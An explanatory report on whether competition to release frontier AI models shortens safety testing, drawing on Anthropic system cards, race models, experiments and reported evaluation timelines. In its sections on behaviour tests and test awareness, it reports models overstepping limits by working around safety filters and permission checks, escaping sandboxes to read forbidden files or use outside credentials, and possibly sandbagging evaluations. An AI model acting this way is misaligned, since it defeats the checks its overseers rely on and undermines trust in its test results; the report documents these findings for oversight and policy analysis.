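# How competition to release AI models affects safety testing and trust in AI companies

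## What is tested before an AI model is released, and who can hold the release back?

AI companies run safety evaluations on each new model before they release it. These tests examine what harm the model could do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, operate computers and advise on laboratory work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies build frontier models and compete to release them first. Critics, including some of the companies' own employees, worry that this competition leaves too little time for testing. They also worry about trust, because if the people closest to a model doubt that it was tested properly, the public has reason to doubt it too.

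Anthropic publishes its testing procedure in some detail, so this section uses its model Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as the example. Anthropic released the model with a system card, the document in which a company reports a model's safety evaluations. Most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from that card.

### One model, from training to release

Training has two broad stages. The model first learns from a very large body of text, and further training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called snapshots, and testers work on several of them. Testers also use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make the finished model refuse dangerous requests. They do this because refusals hide what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards.

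Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) first reports tests for dangerous abilities. In the biology and chemistry tests, experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0.

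In another exercise, five teams of biologists and language-model specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists', which suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set for a notable ability.

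Anthropic judged from all this that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Those two thresholds come from the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards each requires. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first framework paired levels of ability with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. A worrying result therefore need not stop a release. In this case, Anthropic released the model with classifiers, which are filters that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. The general public got Claude Fable 5.1, which has strict filters, and vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters.

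Tests of behaviour examine what the model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Anthropic ran an automated audit, in which software puts the model through many situations and scores its conduct, and also monitored the model's behaviour while staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or launched helper programs with permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that the model did this to finish the user's task. An outside partner also found the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which testers run it, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

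Staff and outside testers then try to get past the safeguards with "jailbreaks", which are requests worded so that a model answers what it should refuse. The company pays people who report them. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. That finding covers only the attacks people had tried by September, and the search continues after release.

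### Why good testing takes time

A model may score low on a test for dangerous abilities because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out, called elicitation, takes skill. Testers may let the model reason at length before it answers, or collect many answers and keep the best. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier tests had lacked such basic techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline because the teams were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", a fairly direct admission that a tight schedule can make the tests worse.

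Odd results need investigation too. One automated biology test for Mythos 5.1 asked the model to design pieces of DNA that would get past the screening of companies that manufacture DNA. Anthropic had come to doubt the test's scoring, which could fail a workable design and pass one that would never produce a virus. Another test measured whether the model could run a manipulation campaign. The score was in the range of concern, but the targets were simulated people, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. Someone has to notice such problems, work out which way they bias the result and decide whether to run a better test, and this work could easily suffer under a deadline. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, Anthropic reported that late in its evaluation process it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what the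 model could do.

A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the November 2026 model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model had, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its conduct in real use harder to predict. Some of the drop might come from better recognition of tests. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests of its ability, a possibility that Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports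 from the company's own assessment. To find out whether test results reflect a model's real conduct and ability, researchers have to build more realistic tests, study the model's internal workings and read records of its use, all of which take longer than computing a score.

A model also keeps changing while people test it. The experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 on biology and chemistry generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative, and the company ran some of the automated tests on the final version. The gap was more visible with Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A gap in that direction is fairly harmless because the test overstates the danger. It is more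 troubling when late training adds an ability or a bad habit after the slow, expensive tests have ended. A careful company would repeat at least some tests on the version it ships, so each late change to the model would take more time.

### Who tests, who decides and who advises

Anthropic's own staff run most of the tests. The teams the company names in its voluntary commitments include a Frontier Red Team, an Alignment Science Team, and a Safeguards team that works with outside experts on forbidden uses.

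External evaluators are organisations outside the company that test a model or review the company's safety evidence. The evaluators for Mythos 5.2 were METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Frontier Design, which had also taken part in the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1. External evaluators see what the company gives them. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's assessments from February 2026, it used public material and a document that the company had shared in confidence.

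The raters who grade or correct a model's answers, mostly contractors, are a much larger and less visible group. Anthropic hires them through other firms to choose between answers, carry out safety evaluations and try to provoke bad behaviour. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* puts their number at about 50,000. The company trains the model on their judgments.

Few of these people have any say over the release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of its safety framework, the steps are these:

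1. Staff specialists assess the risks and write up their findings.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for developing or releasing models may go ahead.
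4. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect some of the directors.

This procedure formally applies to the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it has not released. The system card covers a single new model and how it changes that overall risk. When a new model calls for an update to the risk report, Anthropic generally follows the same steps, and the officer makes the final decision on how the model changes the assessment. The officer is also responsible for approving releases based on these assessments.

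Two executives can hold a model back, and ordinarily nobody else has to agree before it is released. The one exception in the written procedure concerns competition. If the argument for release depends heavily on the claim that rival companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve.

Everyone else has at most an advisory role. External evaluators' findings inform the launch decision, but the evaluators cannot veto it. The policy also provides for outside reviewers who read a nearly complete risk report and publish their opinion of it. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the executives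 have already approved it. Anthropic has written that it wants to move the review earlier. Employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, with a promise of protection from retaliation, and the company must investigate. They have no power to stop a release that follows the rules but seems to them too hasty. The decision procedure does not mention raters.

Anthropic's executives used their discretion to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The company found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and it gave access only to a small number of partners who would use it for defence. Anthropic stated that its safety framework had not required this restriction, so different executives, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could have released the model more widely without violating the framework.

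### Release in steps, and harm before release

Releasing a model to a few partners and later offering a similar one to everyone is an example of iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in steps and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear in use. The argument for it is that real users find problems no laboratory test will, but this also means that users are exposed to those problems. Companies can partly address this objection by starting cautiously. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5.1 filters that also blocked some harmless requests, and in early testing of Fable 5.2 it counted about 55% fewer blocks.

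Companies can make extensive use of their own models without releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's staff were relying heavily on a system known only as Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5, to write software and automate engineering work. The company had no plans to sell it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model used this way can damage the company's systems or interfere with the training and testing of its successors. For this reason, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use began on February 24, 2026, the first time it had held such a review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on review before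 internal deployment.

Testing carries its own risks, and delaying a release would not have prevented any of the following incidents. SC Media reported that three Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview outside their assigned work, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Clubic also reported that the filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms that raters used, across nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later screened those exchanges and found no clear case of malicious use.

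### Three kinds of trust

Insiders are people with first-hand knowledge of how a model is made or tested, including current and former employees, raters and external evaluators. Insiders trust the product if they believe the model works as it should, for instance that its medical answers are sound enough for their own family to use. They trust the company if they believe management will act on bad test results and listen to people who raise them. An insider can have one kind of trust without the other. For example, an engineer may rely on a model every day and still think her employer is reckless about the next one, while a rater may avoid chatbots but have no complaint about the firm that pays him.

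The public has much less information for deciding whether to trust the models and the companies. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, while people outside the company, apart from any reviewers, read a version with passages removed. Testing also increasingly depends on insiders' judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company's conclusion about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Readers have to trust those 16 people and trust that the company would have published a less welcome answer.

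## Why would competition make a company test less?

Longer testing usually means a later release, and a company that holds a model back may lose market share to less cautious competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the pressures on AI developers. It gives a company a reason to test less only under certain conditions, which a small example with invented numbers can show.

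### Two firms and two test schedules

Two firms have each finished training a model, and each can test it for 12 weeks or for 2. The first firm to release earns 100 and the second earns 40. If they release together, each earns 70. The chance of a serious failure is 5% after long testing and 20% after short testing, and a failure costs the firm that released the model an amount F. With F = 100, long testing leaves an expected loss of 5 and short testing an expected loss of 20. One firm's expected earnings are then:

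| | Rival tests for 12 weeks | Rival tests for 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests for 12 weeks | 65 | 35 |
| Firm tests for 2 weeks | 80 | 50 |

Each firm earns 15 more by testing for 2 weeks instead of 12, whatever its rival does. Both therefore test for 2 weeks and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 65 each if both had tested for 12. They still release at the same time and split the market equally, so testing less only raises their risk of failure. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here even though both firms care about safety and know the exact risk.

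The result depends on F. Short testing brings in 30 more in revenue but raises the chance of failure by 15 percentage points, so it is more profitable when 0.15 × F is less than 30, meaning F is below 200. Above 200, long testing is more profitable whatever the rival does. At F = 300, two firms that both test for longer earn 55 each, while a firm that cuts its testing when the other does not would earn 40.

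F includes only what the failure costs the firm. A failure that does 1,000 worth of damage to other people still has an F of 100 if the firm pays only 100. Liability law can raise F by making the firm compensate its victims, and a damaged reputation can raise it by driving customers away. Both work only if someone traces the failure back to the firm. If that happens half the time, F has to exceed 400 for long testing to be worthwhile.

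F also can't exceed what the firm is worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, meaning firms that lack the assets to pay for the harm they might cause. If a firm is worth 150, a court can't take more than 150 from it, which in this example is too little to make it test for longer. This limit is a familiar problem in the economics of accidents. Trout proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy, and he has an interest in it because he works for a company that insures AI risks.

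The advantage of being first and the firm's estimate of how much testing helps matter as much as F. If the first firm earned 80 and the second 60, long testing would pay once F passed about 67. Confident executives might believe that ten more weeks would lower the chance of failure only from 6% to 5%, in which case F would have to exceed 3,000 to change their minds. They might be right, but a firm that has tested for only two weeks has little evidence for that estimate.

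A small change in the payoffs creates a different problem. Suppose that two firms releasing together earn 80 each, perhaps because more customers buy when they can compare products. With F = 200, a firm does best to test for 12 weeks if its rival does (a payoff of 70 rather than 60) and for 2 weeks if its rival does that (40 rather than 30). A believable promise from each firm to test for 12 weeks would then be enough to get both to do so, whereas in the original version each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

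### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of such a race is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- The number of teams is *n*.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
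- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team's score is its skill *c* minus its level of safety *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster leaves everyone with 0. When *μ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

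Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *s* × *e* × ε/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*) and gives a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

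When *μ* = 1 and enmity is at its highest, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the advantage of a little extra speed stays the same. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk.

Information has a more surprising effect. The table gives the probability of disaster for enmity 1 and *μ* = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

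| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks. When all the teams know where everyone stands, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the team in second place. It can be careful if it is far ahead, but it takes hardly any precautions if the two are almost level. AI companies publish test scores and study each other's products closely, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

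There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. With enmity 0.5 and *μ* = 5, for example, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and they seldom beat four others.

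This model gives teams more reason to be careful than the two-firm example does, because a disaster ruins the reckless team along with everyone else. Teams still cut safety. However, the model overstates the pressure on a company that is about to release a product. It assumes that there is only one race, with a single winner, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. In practice, companies release new AI models every few months and the runner-up still has customers, so a company gains much less from winning any one round.

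### What rivals can see of each other

Two economic models from 2026 describe how the race unfolds over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that take AI from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule sets their pace. Each company goes too fast because arriving early improves its chance of a large commercial prize, and because it considers only the share of the added danger that it bears itself.

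In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% with racing and about 4% with the common rule. These are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The model shows how strong the motive to race would have to be in that scenario, but not how strong it actually is.

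Some comparisons within the model are more useful. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, five times the usual share in the model, but could still race, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. One company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. This gives some support to a common industry objection that a company that slows down alone hands the lead to someone else.

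In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop developing at any time but cannot start again. The danger to both depends on the more advanced firm's technology. While the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the danger is large, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too, as in the version of the two-firm example with 80 each. Fudenberg and Koh point to an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused. Such statements are easy to make, but they are consistent with what executives facing a coordination problem would say.

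If each firm sees immediately when the other stops racing, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may keep racing until there is a disaster. Trust also matters because a firm that suspects its rival will never stop has little reason to stop first. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models concern different information. The dangerous information in *Racing to the Precipice* is how capable rivals are, which tells teams how close the race is. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether their rivals are holding back, which lets them hold back too. AI companies know far more about their rivals' capabilities than about their restraint. They see a rival's release date and test scores immediately,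 but they usually learn about its safety testing only from the system card, which comes out with the finished model. Work on unreleased models is even harder to see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, which a firm that broke an agreement could use to get ahead.

### A race with human players

All of these models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do. They recruited participants online between June 2024 and July 2025 and matched them in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 people. Each participant played a company racing one rival for "technological supremacy". The game is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety advance faster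 but risk setting themselves back.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

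Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to how often the player chose Unsafe, and someone who always chose it faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so the loser kept the points from each round.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict Unsafe play.

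The researchers added the 10% group afterwards, and there the figure was 64%. That difference is statistically significant but modest. (One caption in the paper reverses its direction, but the averages are clear.)

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. A single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carries a risk of only 10%, because it is one move out of nine. That move raises expected earnings to about 99 points in the 90% group and about 103 in the 60% group, so the incentive to play Unsafe once is almost the same.

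After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such findings deserve less confidence, since a researcher who tries enough comparisons will usually find something. The clearest pattern concerned the opponent's last move. For a player who had just played Safe and whose position was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The coefficients for an opponent's Unsafe move were 0.640 (p = 0.001) and 0.607 (p = 0.002) in two full statistical models, one of which also accounted for the player's first move in the game.

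The evidence on race position is much weaker, although the claim in the paper's title depends on it. The coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.238 in one full model (p = 0.113) and −0.296 in the other (p = 0.048). The negative sign means that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the effect is barely significant in one model and not significant in the other. It also applies only when both players had just played Safe. If the player had just played Unsafe, a further term of 0.448 or 0.466 more than cancels the effect, so players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

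The registered plan called for a different analysis, which gives each pair of players its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the coefficient for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064), so neither is significant at the usual 5% level. Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe from the beginning.

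A more basic limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival and nobody played for a smaller prize, so the results cannot show that competition made people less safe. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, which might have tempted someone with no competitor. And the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns harm to people outside the company. The experiment gives some reason to think that people become less careful when they see a rival being careless, but it provides much less evidence about the pressure of falling behind.

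### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), a team that included both of the original experimenters, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the Gemini models. The human average was 56%, and individual people varied much more than repeated runs of most models did.

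Every player faced the same payoffs, so something besides the incentives must explain the spread in results. The instructions clearly affected how GPT-5-nano played. In races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the researchers described the company's executive as having a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

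It is also unclear how well such players understand the game. In a detailed check of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but the study's results are better evidence about how language models respond to prompts than about how AI companies respond to competition.

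Pham and colleagues also make it easier to judge the theory behind the human experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han explained their results with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its main setting, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time for maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, respectively. The people in the experiment chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model comes close to these figures only if it includes a great deal of random behaviour, so at best it loosely describes what people did.

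### When competition rewards safety

In the two-firm example, customers care only about which firm releases first. Real customers also care whether the product works, so competition can give companies a reason to test more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a simple version of this to the race game by assuming that, with some probability, the public finds out that a developer ignored safety and nobody adopts its product.

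The same change can be made to the two-firm example. Suppose F stays at 100, but a firm that tests for only 2 weeks may be found out and lose all its revenue. Long testing is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the chance of being found out is above about 21%. That threshold is fairly low, but customers would need some way to learn how much testing a firm had done.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a fuller model, in which one company provides a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Bad answers cost the agencies money. Each agency can reduce those costs by paying for extra safety training, which can also help it take business from its rivals. With five businesses selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each one gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its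 own costs from bad answers as the businesses would gain if they acted together. Competition therefore pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Stiff competition also lowers profits, which leaves a firm with less to gain from any investment, so total spending on safety can fall. More importantly, the competing businesses in this model are the AI provider's customers. The provider itself has no direct rival, and it may spend too little on safety because it can recover only part of the benefit through its fees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in the provider's position, but they also compete with each other.

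Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the kind of harm is probably the most important distinction. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's own customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can complain, sue or leave, so the company has commercial and legal reasons to be careful. Outsiders have no business to withdraw, and if the harm is catastrophic, the company may not have enough money to compensate them. A well-publicised disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did, but the company responsible would bear only part of that loss.

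Competition should therefore affect some tests more than others. A company has good commercial reasons to check whether its model writes working software, gives sound medical answers or deletes a customer's files, but much weaker ones to spend weeks testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most buyers will never notice whether it did that testing well, and the victims of a mistake would mostly be people who aren't its customers.

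### How closely do companies resemble the players?

Many specialists believe the pressure is real. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

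On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They put the chance at 7% if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. That was one of the largest reductions in the survey, which suggests the experts thought the problem fairly tractable.

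The survey responses are opinions that rest partly on the theories described above. Han and Trout are both among the paper's many authors, who include many of the people surveyed. The responses also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When all respondents chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The survey is good evidence that experts take the argument seriously, but it adds little evidence that competition shortens tests.

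Real companies face a weaker trade-off between speed and safety than the players do. A player can only choose between fast and safe, whereas a company can hire more testers, begin testing before training ends or release a model to a few customers first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A company also expects to release many more models, so a visible failure now could hurt its later sales.

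Companies differ from the players in other ways that make the problem worse. The players knew the exact risk of each choice, while a company learns the risk largely through the testing it is tempted to cut. An executive who hopes for an early release can easily find a reason to think the remaining tests will reveal no problems. And because companies cannot see how thoroughly their rivals are testing, they may assume that those rivals are testing very little. If people do copy a careless opponent, as the experiment tentatively suggests, even a false rumour that a rival is rushing might lead a company to test less.

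Nobody in this literature has measured how much a company gains by releasing a few weeks earlier, which is the number that matters most. Armstrong and colleagues let the value of winning depend on an assumed level of enmity, the experimenters fixed the prize at 100 points, and Gan worked backwards from an assumed speed. If customers switch easily between models, a short lead may be worth little, since they can switch again next month. If large customers sign long contracts, or if the leading model helps its maker build the next one faster, a few weeks could be worth a lot.

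The theory can at least be checked. If it is right, companies should cut testing most when a rival is about to release a similar model, and should cut tests for harm to outsiders before tests of whether the product works. If testing time shrinks just as much when no rival is close, the cause is more likely something else, such as automation that lets companies run the same tests faster.

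## Has the time for testing shrunk?

The best-known evidence that testing time has shrunk is an April 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI. Eight people, some of them staff and others outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but some testers had less than a week with o3, which was about to come out. OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

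One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would presumably have missed them. By 2025, though, testers knew about those abilities and could look for them on the first day, so a short test is most likely to miss abilities that nobody has seen before.

OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. The company and its critics therefore agreed that testing had become shorter, but not on whether it had become worse. Some employees were still warning about haste in 2026.

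GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, had drawn a similar complaint. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, according to the Sun Journal's version of the story. The tests took one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. An OpenAI spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

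OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much less hurried process for the same model. It says more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions from early March until late June, about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders spent months testing unfinished versions while the staff responsible for measuring catastrophic risk had a week.

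### How long outside testers have had

Companies seldom publish how long their own staff spent on safety tests, so most of the available figures concern external evaluators. Most of the figures in the table below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to search company and evaluator reports and then spot-checked the results. Among the evaluators, Apollo Research tests models for deception and SecureBio tests them for biological risks.

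| Model | Release | Outside testers | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | About 7 months, counted from the start of recruitment |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | More than 100 people | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
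| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

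The first two rows each cover a whole programme of outside testing, and between them the time before release fell from about seven months to about ten weeks. This is a fairer comparison than the apparent drop from months to days in 2024, because the later rows cover only one or two organisations' work on one release. The fall between the two programmes supports the claim that OpenAI's testing became much shorter after GPT-4.

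METR has the longest series of figures on testing time, and its time with OpenAI's models rose and then fell. It had about a week with the models from late 2024 and early 2025, two or three weeks with o3, three with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Around the time METR was testing o3, other testers complained to the Financial Times that they had less than a week, so OpenAI apparently gave some testers much more time than others.

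The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release access to Anthropic's models shrank. It received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic itself called "fairly short notice". It then had eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) described the Mythos 5.1 decision as a cause of concern in the British government. These are only four models, and Mythos 5.1 may have been an exception, since the institute was one of the external evaluators for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The US government's testers had a one-week window for both Opus models. All these periods are well below the 20 working days described as appropriate for most such evaluations in the EU's code of practice.

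Other companies have reported longer access. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies for the longest continuous period that any outside tester had with a model before release. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the answers as two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Google and xAI did not name their testers, so outsiders cannot check the answers with them. The institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

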